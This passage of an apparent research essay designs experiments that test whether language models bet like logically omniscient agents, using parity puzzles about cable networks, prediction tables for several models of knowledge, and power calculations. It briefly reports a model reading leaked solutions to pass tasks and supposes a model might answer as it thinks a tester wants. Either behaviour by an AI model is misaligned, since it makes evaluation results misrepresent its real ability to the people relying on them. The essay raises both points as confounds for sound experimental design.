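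This comparison holds even if each run reaches a different state by chance. Logically omniscient runs would still give the same frequencies after both prompts, as long as the wording didn't affect their preferences or other beliefs. A reliable difference in frequencies therefore counts against deductive closure.

Claims about several sentences at once need a narrower unit, a run after a fixed passage of reasoning. The experimenter can give the model the same passage three times, followed each time by a question about one of p, q and "p and q". All three answers then draw on the same reasoning, and none can use another as a premise. The model has to answer immediately, because any further reasoning would differ between the three questions.

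This narrower unit would be wrong for the box with the digit of √2, because the information set would include the passage, which may already say that f(1) = 200. In that case, taking the box shows only that the model can use a sentence it has written. If another passage doesn't give the digit, the experimenter might blame a missing premise when the model actually failed to derive the digit from the original prompt.

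Averaging over runs can also hide incoherence. Suppose half the runs give φ a probability of 0.8 and "not φ" 0.6, while the other half give 0.2 and 0.4. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1 as they should, even though no single run's probabilities do.

The opposite mistake is possible with preferences, because the majority choices can form a cycle even when each run ranks the options consistently. If a third of the runs rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No utility function fits this cycle, so an experimenter who treated the majority choices as one agent's preferences would reject Lipman's theory before comparing any prompts. Repeating the three pairwise choices after each of several fixed passages would show whether any one state of the model has cyclic preferences.

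## What experiment would tell the models apart?

Each of the three replacement models can explain why a language model takes a bet more often after a hint. Before the hint, the language model may have been short of time, lacked an idea, or failed to rule out an impossible case. An experimenter has to combine the hint with other changes to separate these explanations, such as giving the language model more time to compute or adding a sentence that mentions the missing idea without asserting anything.

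Lipman's choice between a sure payment and a box is a good starting point, but a digit of √2 is a poor thing to bet on. A language model may have memorised it, and there is no obvious intermediate idea to mention. A puzzle about a network avoids both problems:

> Each cable runs between two of seven stations, A to G, and is either live or dead. The number of live cables is odd at A, B and D, and even at C, E and F. A box holds $200 if the number at G is odd, and nothing if it is even. Choose $120 or the box.

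Each cable touches two stations, so the seven numbers have an even sum, as in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's network problems. Three of the six known numbers are odd, so the number at G must be odd too, and the box is full. If an agent that cares only about expected money thinks odd and even are equally likely, it values the box at $100 and takes the $120. If it works out that the number is odd, it takes the box.

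A program can generate thousands of these puzzles, half of them with an empty box. The empty boxes are needed because an agent that takes 62% of the full boxes and 62% of the empty ones has learned nothing about what is inside. A strong reasoning model will probably solve the seven-station version at once, so the experimenter can add stations until the model takes about half of the full boxes in pilot runs. The experimenter then measures how often one network, with fixed settings, takes the box over fresh runs.

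### Six changes to one prompt

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The premises | Leave out the reading at F, or change it from even to odd |
| An equivalent restatement | Add "The seven numbers add up to an even total", or add "The number at G is odd" |
| A mention | Add "The seven numbers add up to an even total or to an odd one" |
| The reasoning budget | Allow 0, 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens before the choice |
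| The stakes | Multiply both amounts by 10 or by 100 |
| The negation | In a separate conversation, offer a box that holds $200 if the number at G is even |

Without the reading at F, the number at G could be odd or even, so an agent that uses the premises should stop taking the box. If the reading at F is odd, the box is empty. The second row contains a step towards the answer and the answer, both of which already follow from the prompt.

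The added sentences need controls. One control adds "The oldest station is north of the river or it is not" to test whether an extra sentence affects the language model's choices regardless of what it mentions. Another changes the station names and the order of the sentences to measure how much the wording affects those choices.

The bets on both sentences need a second price. Let p be the probability that a run assigns to an odd number at G. With $120 on offer, the run takes the "odd" box only if p is at least 0.6, and the "even" box only if p is at most 0.4. No run can satisfy both conditions, so the two choice rates add up to at most 100%. With $80 on offer, the run takes the "odd" box if p is above 0.4 and the "even" box if p is below 0.6. Every run satisfies at least one condition, so the rates add up to at least 100%.

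These limits hold even if each run reaches its own value of p, as long as the two prompts lead to the same spread of values. A sum outside the limits therefore shows that some runs are incoherent or that the wording of the bet affected their beliefs, but incoherent runs can also produce a sum within the limits.

### What each model predicts

The algorithmic and awareness models describe what an agent knows, but not how it bets when it doesn't know. The predictions below therefore assume that every agent treats odd and even as equally likely until it has worked out the answer. The experimenter can check this assumption with the prompt that omits the reading at F. Given that prompt, an agent that treats odd and even as equally likely will choose the box over $80 but not over $120.

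Except in the first and last rows, the entries show how often an agent takes a full box over $120. An R marks a prediction that follows only after the observer restricts the model. Without the restriction, the model allows any result in that row.

| Change | Partition model | Algorithmic knowledge | Two-gate awareness | Impossible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out F | Never takes the box | Never takes the box (R) | Never takes the box | Never takes the box (R) |
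| Add that the total is even | No change | Rises if the budget was slightly too small (R) | Rises if the idea was missing or the budget was slightly too small (R) | No change (R) |
| Add that G is odd | No change | Rises to 100% (R) | Rises to 100% (R) | Rises to 100% (R) |
| Mention the total | No change | Almost no change (R) | Rises if only the idea was missing (R) | No change (R) |
| Raise the budget | No change | Never falls (R) | Never falls, but rises only if the agent has the idea (R) | Never falls (R) |
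| Raise the stakes and let the agent choose its budget | No change | Never falls (R) | Never falls (R) | Never falls (R) |
| Bet on both sentences | Takes only the full box | Never takes both boxes over $120 (R) | Never takes both boxes over $120 | Never takes both boxes over $120 (R) |

The restrictions on algorithmic knowledge are that the algorithm is sound, searches efficiently with rules the observer wrote down beforehand, and never loses knowledge when given a larger budget. The two-gate model needs the same rules and a vocabulary fixed in advance. It makes two predictions even without the rules or the vocabulary, because its gates can only remove knowledge, so the agent never knows something false.

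The impossible-worlds model needs more assumptions. Every world must give G exactly one reading, the box must pay according to that reading, and a larger budget may remove only impossible worlds. The agent must also recognise whatever follows from a single sentence, a condition called simple implication. The even total follows from the sentence about cables, and the mention follows from any sentence, so neither should change the agent's choices. The number at G follows only from several sentences together, so the agent can still miss it.

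The prediction about stakes also holds only if thinking is costly, as the NIAC condition assumes. With a fixed thinking budget, higher stakes should make no difference in any of the models. If they do, the cause is more likely the agent's attitude to risk than its knowledge.

The awareness agent could instead bet according to the weights of its states, as in Halpern and Pucella's probabilistic version. It would then take every full box, with or without a hint, so this version fails as soon as the partition model does.

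If the rate rises reliably after any of the equivalent restatements, that refutes the partition model. To choose between algorithmic knowledge and two-gate awareness, the experiment needs to test each budget with and without the mention. Only a rate that stays flat at every tested budget without the mention, and rises with it, suggests that the language model was missing an idea.

A rise after the sentence about the even total would count against simple implication. The absence of a rise wouldn't favour impossible worlds, though, because an algorithmic agent that had already thought of the total but miscounted the odd stations would behave the same way. Mentioning the total could also be useless because the argument behind this puzzle is famous, and a model may always think of the total without being prompted. The experimenter therefore needs several families of puzzle, including some that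 depend on less familiar ideas.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the model takes full boxes in 48% of 400 runs with the original prompt, and in 62% of 400 runs when the prompt adds that the total is even. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.48 × 0.52/400 + 0.62 × 0.38/400) ≈ 0.035

The difference of 14 percentage points is about four standard errors. If the sentence had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

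Showing that the model treats two prompts alike takes more data. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because with 400 runs per prompt an ordinary significance test would miss a true difference of five points about 70% of the time. The experimenter can instead use an equivalence test, which means choosing a margin, such as five points, and concluding that the model treats the prompts alike only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With 400 runs per prompt and rates near 50%, the interval extends almost six points either side of the observed difference, so the prompts would fail the test even if their observed rates were identical.

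If the true rates are equal, the number of runs needed per prompt for 80% power is

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05²

where p is the common choice rate. The first number in brackets sets the chance of a false claim at 5%, and the second sets the power. At p = 0.5 this gives about 1,700 runs, and at p = 0.9 about 620. If the prompts really differ by two points, the requirement at p = 0.5 doubles to about 3,400.

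These calculations treat every run as independent, which is wrong if the experimenter repeats a few puzzles many times. In Andrews and Sarkar's study of stock forecasts, GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on all five passes for 95% of questions. If the correlation between runs of the same puzzle is 0.9 and the experimenter runs each of 80 puzzles five times, the 400 runs carry as much information as about 87 independent runs (400/(1 + 4 × 0.9)), and the difference of 14 points is less than two standard errors. Using many puzzles once each is better. Using the same puzzles with both prompts and comparing the results puzzle by puzzle also removes much of the noise.

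The experimenter doesn't have to combine all six changes and can test the missing reading, the stakes and the second box separately. Six versions of the text (the original, the two restatements, the mention and the two controls), four budgets, and full or empty boxes make 48 combinations. At 1,700 runs each, they take about 82,000 runs, less than a quarter of the 365,100 answers that Andrews and Sarkar collected.

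### How errors spread into the transitivity test

Lipman's theory requires transitivity. To refute transitivity, an experiment must show, for three sentences a, b and c, that adding b to a changes nothing and adding c to b changes nothing, but adding c to a changes something. The first two claims need equivalence tests.

If each equivalence test has 80% power, both succeed only 64% of the time, so the experimenter would miss more than a third of the real violations. Raising the power of each test to 90% means both succeed 81% of the time, but takes about 2,200 runs per prompt. Treating two prompts alike also means making the same choices across all bets. With three bets for each claim, six tests have to succeed, and at 80% power per test, all six succeed only 26% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 2,800 runs for each prompt and bet.

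False violations are rare in any one set of three sentences, because all the tests have to succeed, but they become common when an experimenter searches a whole language. Ten sentences require 5,120 comparisons. If no added sentence had any effect, a test with a 5% error rate would still produce about 256 false differences, and each could break transitivity in several places. The experimenter should use one batch of runs to find a suspected violation and a fresh batch to test it.

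The margin causes a different problem, which more data cannot solve. Suppose adding b to a moves the choice rate by four points, adding c to b also moves it by four, and adding c to a moves it by eight. A five-point margin makes this look like a violation, because the first two pairs count as alike and the third doesn't. By Lipman's exact definition, the agent never treated the first two pairs as equivalent, because it responds to every addition. A violation is more convincing when the third difference is several times the margin, as it would be for an agent that never orders a meal for Cleo until someone mentions her.

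### Other explanations for the same choices

Promising a language model money may not change its answers. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. Promising a payment for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. This doesn't prove that such promises have no effect. The researchers had already set reasoning to "high" where it was adjustable, under a cap of 2,048 output tokens, and the models solved four of the tasks at least 90% of the time without any promise. With 20 runs per task, the standard error of the difference between two conditions can also be as large as 16 percentage points for any one model and task.

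The box experiment only requires the model to choose as if it prefers more money to less. To check this, the experimenter can offer it a choice between $120 and $200 in plain view, and then between $120 and tickets with stated chances of winning $200. A model that takes a 70% chance over $120 but refuses a 50% chance values money in the way the design assumes. The experimenter should repeat this check at every level of stakes, because a cautious agent might refuse a risky $20,000 after accepting a risky $200. According to *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), multiplying hypothetical payments leaves people's risk aversion unchanged, while multiplying real ones raises it. Whether a language model's payments are more like hypothetical or real ones is open to debate.

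Memorised answers are easier to prevent, because a program can generate new puzzles for each experiment. Filbry and colleagues invented their proteins for the same reason, and Andrews and Sarkar used stock returns from after their main model's release. The model must also have no way to look up the answer. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol read a leaked solution in 16% of programming tasks at low effort and 75% at very high effort. An experimenter who saw only the success rates could mistake this increased use of leaked solutions for knowledge that grows with the budget.

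A choice between cash and a mysterious box also looks like a test, and a model that recognises it as one might choose the option it predicts the experimenter wants. This would distort the comparison mainly if one prompt looked more like a test than another. The prompt mentioning that the total is even or odd is the most likely to, because people rarely write this. The sentence about the oldest station controls for part of the effect. The experimenter can also set the choice in ordinary work, for example by asking a purchasing assistant to choose between a $120 refund and a warranty that pays $200 under the same condition. If the mention has the same effect in both settings, that effect is unlikely to come from how strange the mention looks in a laboratory puzzle.

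The reasoning budget is the hardest of the six factors to control. Many commercial models let the user choose only an effort level, and Sun and colleagues found that this setting acts more like a multiplier on computation than a cap. Turning reasoning off doesn't always reduce the work. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, because it took more steps instead of reasoning longer at each one.

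Sun and colleagues also found that models sometimes failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol's effort was raised one level on a set of 89 terminal tasks, it solved five it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. These losses may reflect chance rather than a violation of the restriction that a larger budget never removes knowledge. Each task ran only once per level, and in a further check with four runs per task, such losses were about as common as chance would produce.

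With an open model, an experimenter can set the reasoning budget directly. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) forces small models to produce exactly 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 768 tokens of reasoning and then asks for a choice. Because the models always select their most likely next token, a longer passage begins with the whole of the shorter one, and the experimenter can follow a single line of reasoning as it develops. Repeating a prompt therefore also produces the same answer, so the sample has to come from different puzzles. With commercial models, the experimenter should compare runs by the effort level requested rather than by the tokens used, because a model may use more tokens when its reasoning is already going wrong.

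The same number of tokens can also help more on one task than on another. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) divides a game into rounds of gathering evidence and decisions based on that evidence. When it reasoned more, the open model gpt-oss 20b used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on each gathering round and 2,000 to 5,000 on each decision. But its losses fell by only 3.0 percentage points in the gathering rounds, compared with 10.9 in the decisions. A budget of 1,024 tokens on one puzzle is therefore not comparable with the same budget on another.

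More reasoning might also make a model more confident without making it better informed. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes how a model can start with a guess and then mostly generate reasoning that agrees with it. Such a model would take more full boxes as its reasoning budget grew, but also more empty ones, so only a widening gap between the two rates is evidence of knowledge.

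Unreadable answers can also create false differences. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Llama 3.1 70B gave a readable answer to all 16 prompts in only 63% of the Werewolf cases, and the researchers dropped the other cases. If a hint made more answers readable, dropping the unreadable ones could change the choice rate even if the hint had no effect on what the model knew. The experimenter should report unreadable answers as a third outcome.

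### Experiments that already combine some of these changes

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, come closest to crossing payoffs with equivalent descriptions. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets, each with an event to predict, such as a student dropping out. For each case, they combined five pairs of error costs with eight descriptions of the same decision. Some descriptions offered a choice between a certain payment and one that depended on the event. With two runs of each combination, this made 16,000 prompts. They tested six small models on these prompts in three ways: asking for a direct answer, asking for reasoning first, or showing a worked example.

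Before training, the models often acted against their own stated probabilities. They also changed those probabilities when payoffs appeared, although the evidence stayed the same. Training on the correct procedure made them much more coherent, including on descriptions they had not seen. Elsewhere in the study, Yamin and colleagues replaced one of the costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. This control would also suit the box experiment.

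The evidence in these cases never settles whether the event will happen, so a changed probability is not a failed deduction. But a stated probability and two costs determine which action has the lower expected cost. When a model's output includes all three and it picks the action with the higher expected cost, it has failed to apply a rule to premises it has already stated.

*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* combines exact budgets with changes in the order of the options. Six models choose a bid from a menu that lists each bid's chance of winning, so the best choice can be calculated from the prompt. Each model makes 648 decisions at each budget. This experiment is the closest existing match to the part of the design that varies the budget, but it doesn't add hints or compare logically equivalent information.

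Andrews and Sarkar's study includes a test of what happens when a prompt states a consequence of information it already contains. Their prompts listed 60 past returns and asked how likely the next one was to fall in a given range. In one version they added how many of the 60 fell in each range, which the model could have counted for itself. This made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities significantly more coherent, whereas telling the model to count the returns itself made them much less coherent. If the model had already worked out the counts from the list, supplying them should have made no difference, so the result is consistent with a computational limit. It is not conclusive, because the counts may also have suggested that the model should rely on past frequencies.

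They also asked about two events in the same prompt. The answers became more coherent when the two were an event and its complement, and less coherent when they were less closely related. Asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the incoherence. The two boxes in the network puzzle therefore have to appear in separate conversations, or the first question will help the model answer the second.

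The wording of the second box matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) crosses positive and negative questions with five ways of asking whether a conclusion holds. It warns that a question such as "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree. Describing the number as "even" instead of "not odd" avoids this.

*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) asks language models whether to give a task to a human worker or an AI, with the stakes unspecified, low, medium or high, and records how many reasoning tokens the models use. No right answer follows from the prompts, so longer reasoning could not show that a model had deduced more.

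Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, varied the difficulty of a task instead. The models were given a list of trials and 3 to 16 candidate variables, and had to find which two determined an outcome. Their responses grew longer with more candidates and more trials, although nobody offered a reward or charged for tokens. So if a model reasons longer when the stakes are higher, the experimenter has to check that the larger amounts didn't also make the problem harder to calculate.

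Cherep and colleagues tested the nudges in their basket game with and without instructions to reason step by step. In games with a default option, these instructions barely changed how much the models looked inside the baskets before choosing. The models they tested are now old, and those models paid to reveal hidden information, not to work out a consequence of what they had already read. Filbry and colleagues combined consequences with computation, but they measured probabilities rather than choices.

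None of these experiments appears to use a prompt that mentions a concept without asserting anything about it, so the clearest difference between algorithmic knowledge and two-gate awareness remains untested. None seems to cross a series of exact budgets with hints that follow from the prompt, or to vary the stakes of a bet that the model could settle by deduction. The transitivity test also remains to be done, and would need equivalence tests on several bets after each information set, with far more runs per prompt than most of these studies used.
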